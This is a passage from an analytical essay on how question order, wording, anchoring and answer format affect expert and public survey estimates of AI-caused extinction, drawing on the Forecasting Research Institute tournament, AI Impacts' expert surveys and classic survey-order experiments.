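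In a survey on AI catastrophe, then, showing respondents a list of other people's estimates can improve their individual answers and still make the median less informative. Someone who wants the best possible estimate for their own decisions benefits from reading what others have said, but a researcher who wants to know what 29 experts think would do better to ask before showing them anything. If the experts have all partly adopted the same estimate, their answers provide less evidence than if they had worked separately. The benefit to individuals is also less certain for forecasters of extinction than for earnings forecasters, who learn the right answer within weeks and can find out whose views deserve weight.

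The tournament's first stage nearly allowed for both independent and informed forecasts. The organisers could have obtained both by collecting one answer before releasing the background material and another afterwards, though they would still have needed a comparison group that answered twice without seeing the list.

Even then, an earlier answer might have influenced the first recorded one. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the recruitment notice, asked anyone interested to answer some initial questions about their views on existential risk, so many participants had put an opinion in writing before the tournament began.

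### One's own earlier answers

In the question about AI, forecasters gave the probability of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, in that order. A forecaster who had just written a tiny number for 2030 might have anchored on it and set the 2100 number too low. The medians show little sign of this.

| Extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
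| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The period up to 2100 was about ten times as long as the period up to 2030, but the experts' median for 2100 was 150 times as high as their median for 2030, and the superforecasters' was 3,800 times as high. People evidently did more than scale up their first answer in proportion to the time. They may still have adjusted that answer too little, and only a comparison with a group that answered for 2100 first could show whether they did.

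Reversing the order might have changed the 2030 figure more. An expert who began with 3% for 2100 and spread the risk evenly over the years would have given about 0.3% for 2030, roughly fifteen times the actual median. Someone in a hurry might do this, even though an even spread makes little sense if the danger depends on AI that nobody has built yet.

Asking about catastrophe before extinction raises a similar problem. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The final median forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Extinction is at least as bad as catastrophe, so it can hardly be more likely. Someone who has answered 2% for catastrophe can't then answer 5% for extinction without contradicting themselves or changing their first answer. If the extinction question had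 come first, the same person might have answered 5% and then given a higher number for catastrophe. The order can therefore affect answers even when people are only trying to be consistent.

That consistency is often desirable, since it can expose a careless answer. A commenter on Hadshar's post quoted a participant who recalled people giving a higher probability to something happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. People can notice this mistake when a survey puts the dates side by side. Asking different groups about different dates prevents one answer from influencing another but removes this check.

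A questionnaire after the tournament shows how hard it can be to recognise a repeated answer. Participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI able to replace human labour cheaply) had arrived by 2070, and then estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%, up from 0.225% and 2% when the question was about extinction caused by AI. The new question named no cause, and the tournament's superforecasters and experts had already given medians of 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause. The increases look like a reasonable response to the assumption, but some people may have treated the new question as the one about extinction from any cause and given roughly the same answer, though the match could also be a coincidence.

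People can also give a very different answer when a new question clearly differs from an earlier one. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics, who had put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, gave a 30% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

When the question stays the same, answers seem much more stable. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute asked a few of the tournament's forecasters whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and they mostly didn't. They may have anchored on their old numbers, or expected that kind of progress all along. Karger and colleagues favour a third explanation for the lack of movement during the tournament itself. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they were unlikely to be proved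 wrong.

### Asking for the extremes first

Some procedures for consulting experts are designed to keep them from anchoring on their own first guess. In the IDEA protocol (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately, see each other's answers, discuss them and answer privately again. For each probability, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with a plausible range. Experts then give the value they think the true one is equally likely to be above or below, and then further points that describe how their uncertainty is spread.

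The reasoning is that a person who starts with a best guess may anchor on it and give too narrow a range. Starting with the extremes makes them think about why the answer might be very low or very high, much like the instruction to consider the opposite.

Tests have given only weak support for asking about the extremes before the best guess. If best guesses acted as anchors, asking for one first should make people's ranges narrower. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, found that people who first wrote down their own best guess were, if anything, less overconfident. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that people gave better ranges when they considered the low and high ends as separate questions. That supports asking about both extremes, but not necessarily before the best guess.

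Supporters of IDEA often cite *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), which compared two ways of asking epidemiologists and ecologists for ranges. One fixed the confidence level in advance, for example at 80%. The other let experts choose a range and then say how confident they were that it contained the true value. The second method reduced overconfidence, but experts gave their limits before their best guess with both methods, so the study can't show whether that order helps.

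For very small probabilities, an expert's own upper and lower limits could become anchors. Suppose an expert says that the chance of extinction from AI is at least 0.01% and at most 20%. The arithmetic midpoint is about 10%, while the midpoint in orders of magnitude is about 0.45%. Someone who starts with the limits and then looks for a compromise could easily choose 10% without realising how much it favours the upper limit.

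A range from each forecaster would still have shown how unsure that person was, which the tournament's results don't. As a commenter pointed out beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the confidence intervals that the institute published describe uncertainty about the group's median. An expert who answers 3% with a range from 2% to 5% has a fairly definite view, but one who answers 3% with a range from 0.001% to 60% might accept almost any number on a list of earlier estimates as reasonable. The list could probably change the second expert's answer most.

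## The AI Impacts surveys: four ways of asking researchers about extinction

Everyone in the 2022 tournament answered the same question about extinction from AI, so its results can't show how much the wording mattered. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction in four ways and assigned three of the wordings at random.

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published papers the previous year at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 each to take a survey of about 15 minutes. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. According to Grace and colleagues, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those with working addresses, and 95% of them finished the survey.

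### The questions and the results

One question went to all respondents. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

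Near the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause this. A quarter estimated the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause it. The remaining quarter received the first question with a time limit of 100 years.

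| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In places, Grace and colleagues describe the shares for the last three questions as the share of respondents who gave *more* than 10%. That can't be right for the question about control, because the median answer was 10% and at most half of respondents can give an answer above the median.

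The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Even on the first question, which has the lowest mean, one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 25%. Still, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

### A narrower question with higher answers

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the researchers who were asked about control gave higher answers. Their median was twice as high, a shift of 0.75 in log-odds, and their mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Judging from the group sizes and the spread of the answers, chance alone would produce such a large gap between the means in fewer than 1 in 100 surveys. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern in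 much smaller groups.

Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine, as describing a scenario can. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control, and a 40% chance that this would lead to extinction. The researcher should answer 12%, but would answer 40% after misreading the question. AI Impacts could find out how common this mistake is by asking for the two probabilities separately.

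The 100-year time limit made little difference. The median was 5% with or without it, and the 1.8-point gap between the means could easily be due to chance. The similar answers may be reasonable, since respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a danger that arrives with such machines would mostly fall within 100 years. But respondents may also have paid little attention to the time limit.

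The question with five outcomes is harder to reconcile with the others. The mean probability for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question about extinction, when it should have been higher. "Extremely bad" covers extinction and presumably most other permanent disasters, and respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would exist. The groups were random samples of the same people, so respondents on average gave extinction, the narrower outcome, a higher probability later in the same survey.

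Dividing up 100% may have reminded people to leave some probability for good and middling outcomes, which a question about extinction alone doesn't mention. Partition dependence would also push the answers in this direction, since the first question lists five outcomes and the later ones suggest only two. Or the questions in between may have made people more worried. AI Impacts did not randomise this part of the survey, so its results can't separate these explanations.

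Grace and colleagues emphasise that the medians were 5% or 10% for all four questions, and take this as a sign that the answers are robust. But when people answer in round numbers, many answers can change without changing the median. On the question with five outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, and 37.8% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth therefore gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of those probably answered exactly 5%. A change in the question would have to move about 8% of all respondents from that group to a lower answer to bring the median below 5%, or move about 12% to an answer of 10% or more to raise the median to 10%.

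### Results from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, included only the question with five outcomes. The table gives the median for each question in the first three surveys, followed by the mean where available.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5%, mean 14% | 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | Not asked | 5%, mean 15.7% | 5%, mean 16.2% |
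| The same, from inability to control AI | Not asked | 10%, mean 20.5% | 10%, mean 19.4% |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5%, mean 14.4% |

The 2022 results come from smaller groups of 559 people for the first question, 149 for the second and 162 for the third. A fourth survey followed in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

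Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell by 5 points, while the mean for extinction from AI advances rose slightly. If researchers had become less worried about AI, both should have fallen. The mean for "extremely good" outcomes also fell, so respondents had moved away from both extremes.

The explanation may be changes to the survey itself. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions new questions and changes to the question order. AI Impacts also recruited from six venues instead of two, but this probably mattered less, because researchers from the two original venues answered similarly to those from the other venues.

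### The order of the questions

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, described the order of the main questions in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

| Place in the 2023 survey | Question | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Second | How much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve | About half |
| Third | Dividing 100% among five outcomes | Everyone |
| Near the end | One of the three extinction questions | Everyone |
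| Last | Personal background | Everyone |

Everyone therefore rated good and bad outcomes before reaching the final question about extinction. This weakens the argument that the four questions support one another. A researcher who has just given 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" may repeat that number at the end, because of anchoring or a wish to be consistent. Each of the three final wordings went to a different random group, so they are independent of one another, but all three groups had answered the same earlier question. To measure that question's influence, AI Impacts would need a group that was asked about extinction without it. The 7-point difference between the means does show that many people were willing to change their number.

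The scenarios in the second question were mostly familiar harms, including deepfakes and other false information, authoritarian control, discrimination and inequality. Grace points out that half of the respondents considered these before the survey mentioned extinction. But the list also included dangerous groups obtaining engineered viruses, and a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were badly set. Rating the list could therefore have moved later answers about extinction in either direction.

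Because AI Impacts chose at random who saw the list, the data already contain an experiment on question order. An analyst could compare the later answers of people who rated the scenarios with those of people who did not. With roughly 1,300 people in each group, this comparison would probably detect a difference of 3 points in the mean answer to the final extinction question. The analyst should compare means or whole distributions, because the medians move so little.

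Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone else has made it. Making it should not take long, because the anonymised answers are public and AI Impacts published a reanalysis by Ben Weinstein-Raun, with its code, in December 2024.

The list of scenarios seems to have been new in 2023, so it could be a cause of the fall in the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes. But it can't easily explain the whole fall. If the half who did not see the list still averaged 14%, the other half would have had to average only 4% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. A 10-point effect from one set of ratings would be remarkable, and it would be immediately obvious from a comparison of the two halves.

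The survey may contain a second experiment of the same kind. Some respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine may follow its instructions to the letter and produce results nobody wanted, then rated how important the problem was. Others said how much society should prioritise AI safety research. AI Impacts reports 1,322 answers to the first question and 1,329 to the second. The total is almost exactly the number of people who finished the survey, which suggests that each respondent received one or the other. If these questions came before the final one about extinction, as seems likely, comparing the two groups would show whether reading an argument for danger raises the probability people give.

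### What stayed the same in every version

Comparing the three final wordings shows whether naming a cause or a deadline changes the answers. Every respondent gave probabilities as percentages, and none saw example odds or chose from a list of values, so the survey can't show the effect of the answer format or of examples. In particular, it can't show whether researchers would have given much lower answers in the "1 in X" format, as the public did when it also saw a list of unlikely events.

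The five outcomes always ran from best to worst. Someone who fills in the list from the top may give generous shares to the first few outcomes and leave the rest for "extremely bad". Reversing the list for a random half of respondents would show whether this happens.

All four questions also mentioned human extinction. In the question with five outcomes, it was the only example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Some respondents may have taken that category to mean little besides extinction, and given it a lower probability than they would have given to, say, a permanent worldwide dictatorship. In the other three questions, the outcome was extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

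Grace counts this as one of the survey's limitations, because nobody knows how much of the stated probability refers to everyone dying. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction. Reporting the result as "a 5% chance of human extinction" may therefore overstate how likely researchers think extinction is.

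AI Impacts did test the effect of an example in another part of the survey. The question about prioritising safety research gave four examples of such research, and a random half of respondents saw a fifth, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups gave almost identical answers. This is weak evidence about example odds, though. The fifth example added a topic to a list, and respondents answered on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more", so they had no number to move towards.

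### Earlier surveys with similar questions

Other researchers have asked similar questions and got different results. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022. They contacted 2,652 people, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues list the survey's median answers for the same five outcomes, including 2% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

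The gap between 2% and the ESPAI's 5% is about 0.95 in log-odds, more than the difference between any two of the ESPAI's own medians. The outcomes were the same and the respondents came from a similar pool, so the wording of the categories can hardly explain the gap. The surrounding questions, who took part and events at the time may all have contributed. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 2% and 5%, so a modest change in opinion could also move the median a long way in log-odds.

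Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean probabilities for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" add up to 27%, which is fairly close. Means suit this comparison better than medians because the ESPAI's means add up to 100% across the five outcomes, while its medians add up to only 75%. But both figures cover bad outcomes of every degree, and much of the 27% refers to futures that are merely worse than today.

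Michael and colleagues avoided probabilities in their 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Each respondent had to decide how likely something must be to count as "plausible", so the result can't be translated into a probability. Someone who gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance could reasonably agree or disagree.

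### Critics of the framing

After AI Impacts released the 2023 results, several researchers objected to its approach in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that the survey's way of asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He also objected to questions that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher expects.

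That assumption can't have produced the highest answers. It appeared in the question with five outcomes, which had the lowest mean, but not in the three extinction questions. Respondents might have kept making the assumption until the end of the survey, but then it should have raised their answers to the earlier question at least as much.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part in the survey. Van Erven complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen, and so drew attention away from more urgent problems. One of the three wordings did name a mechanism, though only in general terms, and it received the highest answers. A detailed account of how AI might kill everyone could have a different effect, since respondents might find particular steps implausible.

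Dietterich's broader point, that merely asking about extinction suggests it is a serious possibility, is harder to assess. Every version of the survey mentioned extinction, so there is no comparison group. AI Impacts could ask some respondents to describe the worst thing they expect from AI before mentioning any examples. That would show how many think of extinction unprompted, though not what probability they would give it.

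Grace told the magazine that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered the risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Grace and the critics disagree partly about the purpose of asking. Dietterich wanted a careful analysis of each risk and did not think most respondents were doing one. Grace does not claim that they were, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* calls the answers rough estimates and argues that their main value is to refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

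Dietterich also said that the survey focused on how much to worry rather than on policy. It did include some questions about what should happen. When asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% of respondents chose a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two questions are too different to measure how far opinion has moved.

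Other objections concerned who responded. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues confirmed the second point, finding that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as others. But this made little difference to the results, since 59% of these highly cited respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people with more than 20 years in their field, the share was 48%.

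Critics also suspected that people who worry about AI were keener to take part, or that sceptics gave up when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace replies that too few people dropped out for this to matter. Even if the missing 5% were all among the least concerned, the medians would still be 5%. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. Grace thinks many of them had probably left before the third page, where extinction first came up.

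Grace's main evidence against this kind of bias is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it. However, the same result gives some reason to worry about question design. The descriptions these respondents could choose included "I can't remember thinking about this", so many of them must have made up their estimate on the spot. People without a settled view should be the most sensitive to the format of the question, and they may have chosen 5% because it feels low but not dismissive.

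### Whether "5%" means 5%

The public's estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when people answered in the form "1 in X" and saw a list of everyday odds. If researchers are similar, an answer of 5% might mean something like 0.01%. Grace and colleagues accept that examples might lower their respondents' estimates too, but expect training in AI and mathematics to reduce the effect. Grace gives several more reasons for doubt in the FAQ.

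People who believe the chance is 0.0001% but feel they should write a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Grace finds it hard to see how they would end up at 5%. But the same reasoning applies to the public, whose median for extinction from any cause was also 5% at first and still fell to 1 in 15 million.

Grace also argues that if "5%" means less than 1%, it is unclear what "10%" or "50%" would mean, and many researchers gave answers that high. It would be strange if many true beliefs were above 10% but hardly any were near 5%. This is a good argument against the idea that one group failed to express a tiny number. It is weaker if people use the 0% to 100% range as a rating scale, as the forensic professionals seemed to do when they judged psychiatric patients. Then "5%" might mean "low" and "50%" might mean "I have no idea", and a different format could change both answers.

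The public's result is also a single, surprising finding, and even if other researchers repeat it, the lower answers might not be more accurate. Grace is right about both points. They are reasons not to replace the researchers' 5% with a smaller number, but they don't show that the figure would still be 5% if the question format changed.

Finally, Grace argues that if a few examples of unlikely events could permanently lower people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest ones, since they would have come across such examples already. But the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 9% among researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

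But people who are worried about AI have more reason to think about it, which could produce this pattern whatever effect examples have. Someone who reads about AI risk will also probably see other people's forecasts of 5% or 10% much more often than the odds of being killed by lightning. If those forecasts act as anchors, reading more would keep estimates high.

Part of the supporting data also looks wrong. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10%, as did 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. That makes about 1,000 people, but only about 1,020 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more. Almost none of the remaining 970 or so, who had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount, could therefore have answered 10% or higher. That is hard to believe, and the medians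 of 9% and 5% are probably a safer guide.

AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random, so its next survey could test this directly by varying the answer format and the list of everyday odds separately. If the median stayed near 5% in every group, researchers would be far less sensitive to the format than the public. If it fell to 1 in 10,000 among those who saw the list and answered as "1 in X", the 5% that AI Impacts has reported since 2016 would depend heavily on how it asks the question.

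## Earlier questions about jobs, benefits and harms

The largest gap in the ESPAI that question order might explain is between two forecasts of when machines will outperform people. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of two questions. 1,714 researchers estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers into a forecast, which gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

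Katja Grace meant "task" to include whole occupations. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the date for jobs should be the same as the date for tasks or slightly earlier. The LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by a former AI Impacts employee, shows that the date for jobs has been much later in all three surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
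|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. About half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates no more than 50 years ahead, so forecasts for the next century rely on extending a curve beyond their answers. But the forecasts for a 10% chance, which need much less extrapolation, show a similar pattern. They were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, or 4 and 14 years after the survey. That makes the wait for occupations 3.5 times as long as the wait for tasks, compared with 3.9 times at the 50% mark.

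People who cite the survey usually give only the earlier date. In *2022 ai expert survey results*, AI Impacts admitted that its headline forecast was biased because it left out the occupations question. Tom Adamczewski later combined both sets of answers from 2023 and got a date of 2073.

### What the occupations group answered first

Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, the 774 researchers estimated when four specific ones would be: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. The tasks group did not answer these earlier questions about individual occupations.

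These questions could easily have led people to give later dates. Someone who has just written that machines won't match mathematicians for 80 years can't sensibly say that machines will be able to do every job in 30. The tasks group didn't have to name the hardest task they could think of, so they could give a date without considering a difficult task. If this explains the gap, the earlier questions may have improved the answers by making people think about difficult cases, and 2047 may be the less carefully considered date. The four occupations could also have acted as ordinary anchors, with a distant date for surgeons making the final date later.

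According to the LessWrong post, the tasks group had examples too, because these researchers first estimated dates for four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. Respondents expected machines to do most of the 39 tasks within ten years, but to match surgeons and AI researchers later than any of them. If people used the examples to judge what "every task" or "every occupation" covered, the tasks group would give an earlier date.

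However, the occupations group probably also estimated dates for some tasks. Grace and colleagues write that each respondent did so for four tasks, and that each task received around 250 estimates. That would require about 2,400 respondents, nearly as many as the two groups combined. It is unclear whether the occupations group estimated these dates before or after answering about jobs.

The post suggests checking whether people who received easier tasks gave earlier dates for all tasks. AI Impacts chose the tasks at random, so a difference would show that the examples affected the dates, provided that respondents saw the examples first.

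### Other explanations for the gap

The two questions also differed in wording. Only the tasks group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers who expected a war or another disaster to hold science back might therefore have given later dates for occupations. The post's author doubts that many respondents read the instructions so closely or thought such a disruption was likely.

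AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. But "full automation of labor" sounds like adoption, and some people may have answered about that instead. Others may have thought of tasks as narrow and well specified, and of jobs as including vaguer responsibilities.

Respondents may also have had physical work in mind when they thought about jobs but not when they thought about tasks. The occupations they expected to last longest are some evidence against this. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues sorted these occupations into categories. The most common was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, media and sport (39). If manual skill were the main obstacle, we would expect more respondents to name electricians and plumbers. However, respondents may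 have overestimated how hard their own profession is to automate.

A commenter on the LessWrong post offered a more psychological explanation. Machines that did every job would also manage companies and run governments, which would amount to an AI takeover. Some researchers might put the date far off because they don't want to accept that prospect. But machines that could do every task could also govern, so this explains the gap only if the word "occupations" makes the implication more obvious.

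Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what causes the gap, and their design could not identify the cause. Random assignment shows that something about the two sets of questions changed the answers, but AI Impacts varied the wording, the instructions and the earlier questions together. To isolate the effect of the earlier questions, AI Impacts could ask one group about all tasks and another about all occupations. Before that question, a random half of each group would estimate when the four jobs will be automated and name the last job to be automated.

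The existing data might also show whether estimating when jobs will be automated affects later answers about catastrophe. Someone who has just predicted full automation in a century may see less danger than someone who has predicted it in 24 years. AI Impacts asked about extinction near the end of the survey, so an analyst could compare the extinction estimates of the two timing groups. The groups are large enough for an analyst to detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in the mean.

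### Classic experiments on question order

Earlier questions, like answer choices, can change people's answers by influencing how they interpret a question, what they recall and how they form a response.

Earlier questions can affect later answers by creating pressure to be consistent or fair. In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries and let them report the news as they saw it. Only 37% said yes when this question came first, compared with 73% when it came right after a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55% and 75%. They also found that support for letting American reporters into Communist countries fell from 82% when that question came first to 64% when it came second. Many people apparently felt they had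 to apply the same rule to both sides once they had considered both.

An earlier question can also make certain facts easier to recall. In 1988, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. Students who had just thought about their love lives seem to have used that to judge their lives as a whole. This is assimilation, because the later answer moved towards what the earlier question had brought to mind.

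This kind of effect may not change the average. Students who dated often could report more happiness and students who rarely dated could report less, leaving the mean the same. Similarly, a question about AI's benefits might make enthusiasts less worried about extinction and sceptics more worried, and a surveyor who compared only medians would miss the effect.

The third effect is contrast, and a common form of it is subtraction. When a general question follows a specific one, people may assume that the surveyor wants to hear about everything else, since in conversation it would be odd to ask for the same information twice. Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai tested this in 1991 with questions about marriage and life satisfaction. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. When the marriage question came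 first but an introduction presented the two questions as a pair, the correlation was only 0.18. People seem to have left their marriages out of their general answers because they had just described them.

Contrast can also shift overall levels of support. Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. About 61% said yes when this question came first, compared with 48% when it followed a question about abortion when the baby has a serious defect. Most people supported abortion in the case of a defect, and some may then have assumed that the broader question excluded that case. Or a woman's wish to have no more children may have seemed a weaker reason when compared with a medical one.

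Some of these experiments are more reliable than others. Many Labs 2, a replication project published in 2018, repeated the comparison of relationship and life satisfaction with more than 7,000 people. Asking about the relationship first did not strengthen the correlation, and if anything slightly weakened it. Assimilation surely happens in some surveys, but we can't assume a specific question will always produce it.

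Survey researchers still take question order seriously. Chase Harrison of Harvard University told The Journalist's Resource that when a result doesn't fit what is generally known about an issue, question order is often involved. The Pew Research Center, which repeats many questions to track public opinion, tries to keep their wording and the questions around them similar from one survey to the next.

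### Why asking about benefits first could work either way

If a survey asks about AI's benefits before asking for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, the classic question-order effects give plausible reasons to expect either lower or higher estimates.

| Effect of the benefit questions | What the respondent might think | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | "AI could cure diseases, so it is mostly a good thing." | Lower |
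| Consistency | "I have just said that AI will help humanity." | Lower |
| Fairness | "I have given the benefits their due, so I should take the dangers seriously too." | Higher |
| Contrast | "Compared with all that progress, AI's dangers look alarming." | Higher |
| Belief in AI's power | "A machine that can cure cancer could also do great damage." | Higher |

The last row describes how recalling facts about AI's benefits could make people more worried. A question about curing cancer suggests both that AI is good and that it is powerful, and a respondent might use either idea when answering a later question about extinction.

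Optimists don't have to give a low number to be consistent. In the 2023 ESPAI, 64% of researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, measures perceived benefits and perceived risks with separate sets of four questions because a person can rate both highly.

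Asking about specific harms first could also raise or lower the answer to a later question. If the later question is broad, respondents might subtract the harms they have already reported. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, including a 4% chance of doing so through engineered viruses. After giving 4% for viruses, the researcher might answer a question about catastrophe from AI with 6%, meaning catastrophe by any other means. The published figure would then be 4 points too low, even though the researcher's beliefs hadn't changed.

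Researchers could prevent that mistake by telling respondents to include the harms they have already considered. It would be harder to keep respondents from viewing extinction differently after thinking about something else.

### Headlines about extinction, harms and benefits

The best experiments so far varied what people read before judging AI's risks, not which questions they answered. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems AI is already causing. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific for three studies between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

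Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated statements about AI on scales from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

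| Rating after headlines about existential risk, compared with no headlines | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| The same, 1 to 10 | Not measured | Not measured | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| The same, 1 to 10 | Not measured | Not measured | +0.14 |
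| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it. The effect was modest, since a rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step and the rest not moving. It was statistically significant in both studies that used that scale, but not on the ten-point scale after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

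The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of a reduction was a drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In the third and largest study, the corresponding rating rose slightly. There is also little evidence that worry spread from one kind of risk to the other, since only the first study found a significant rise in AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm.

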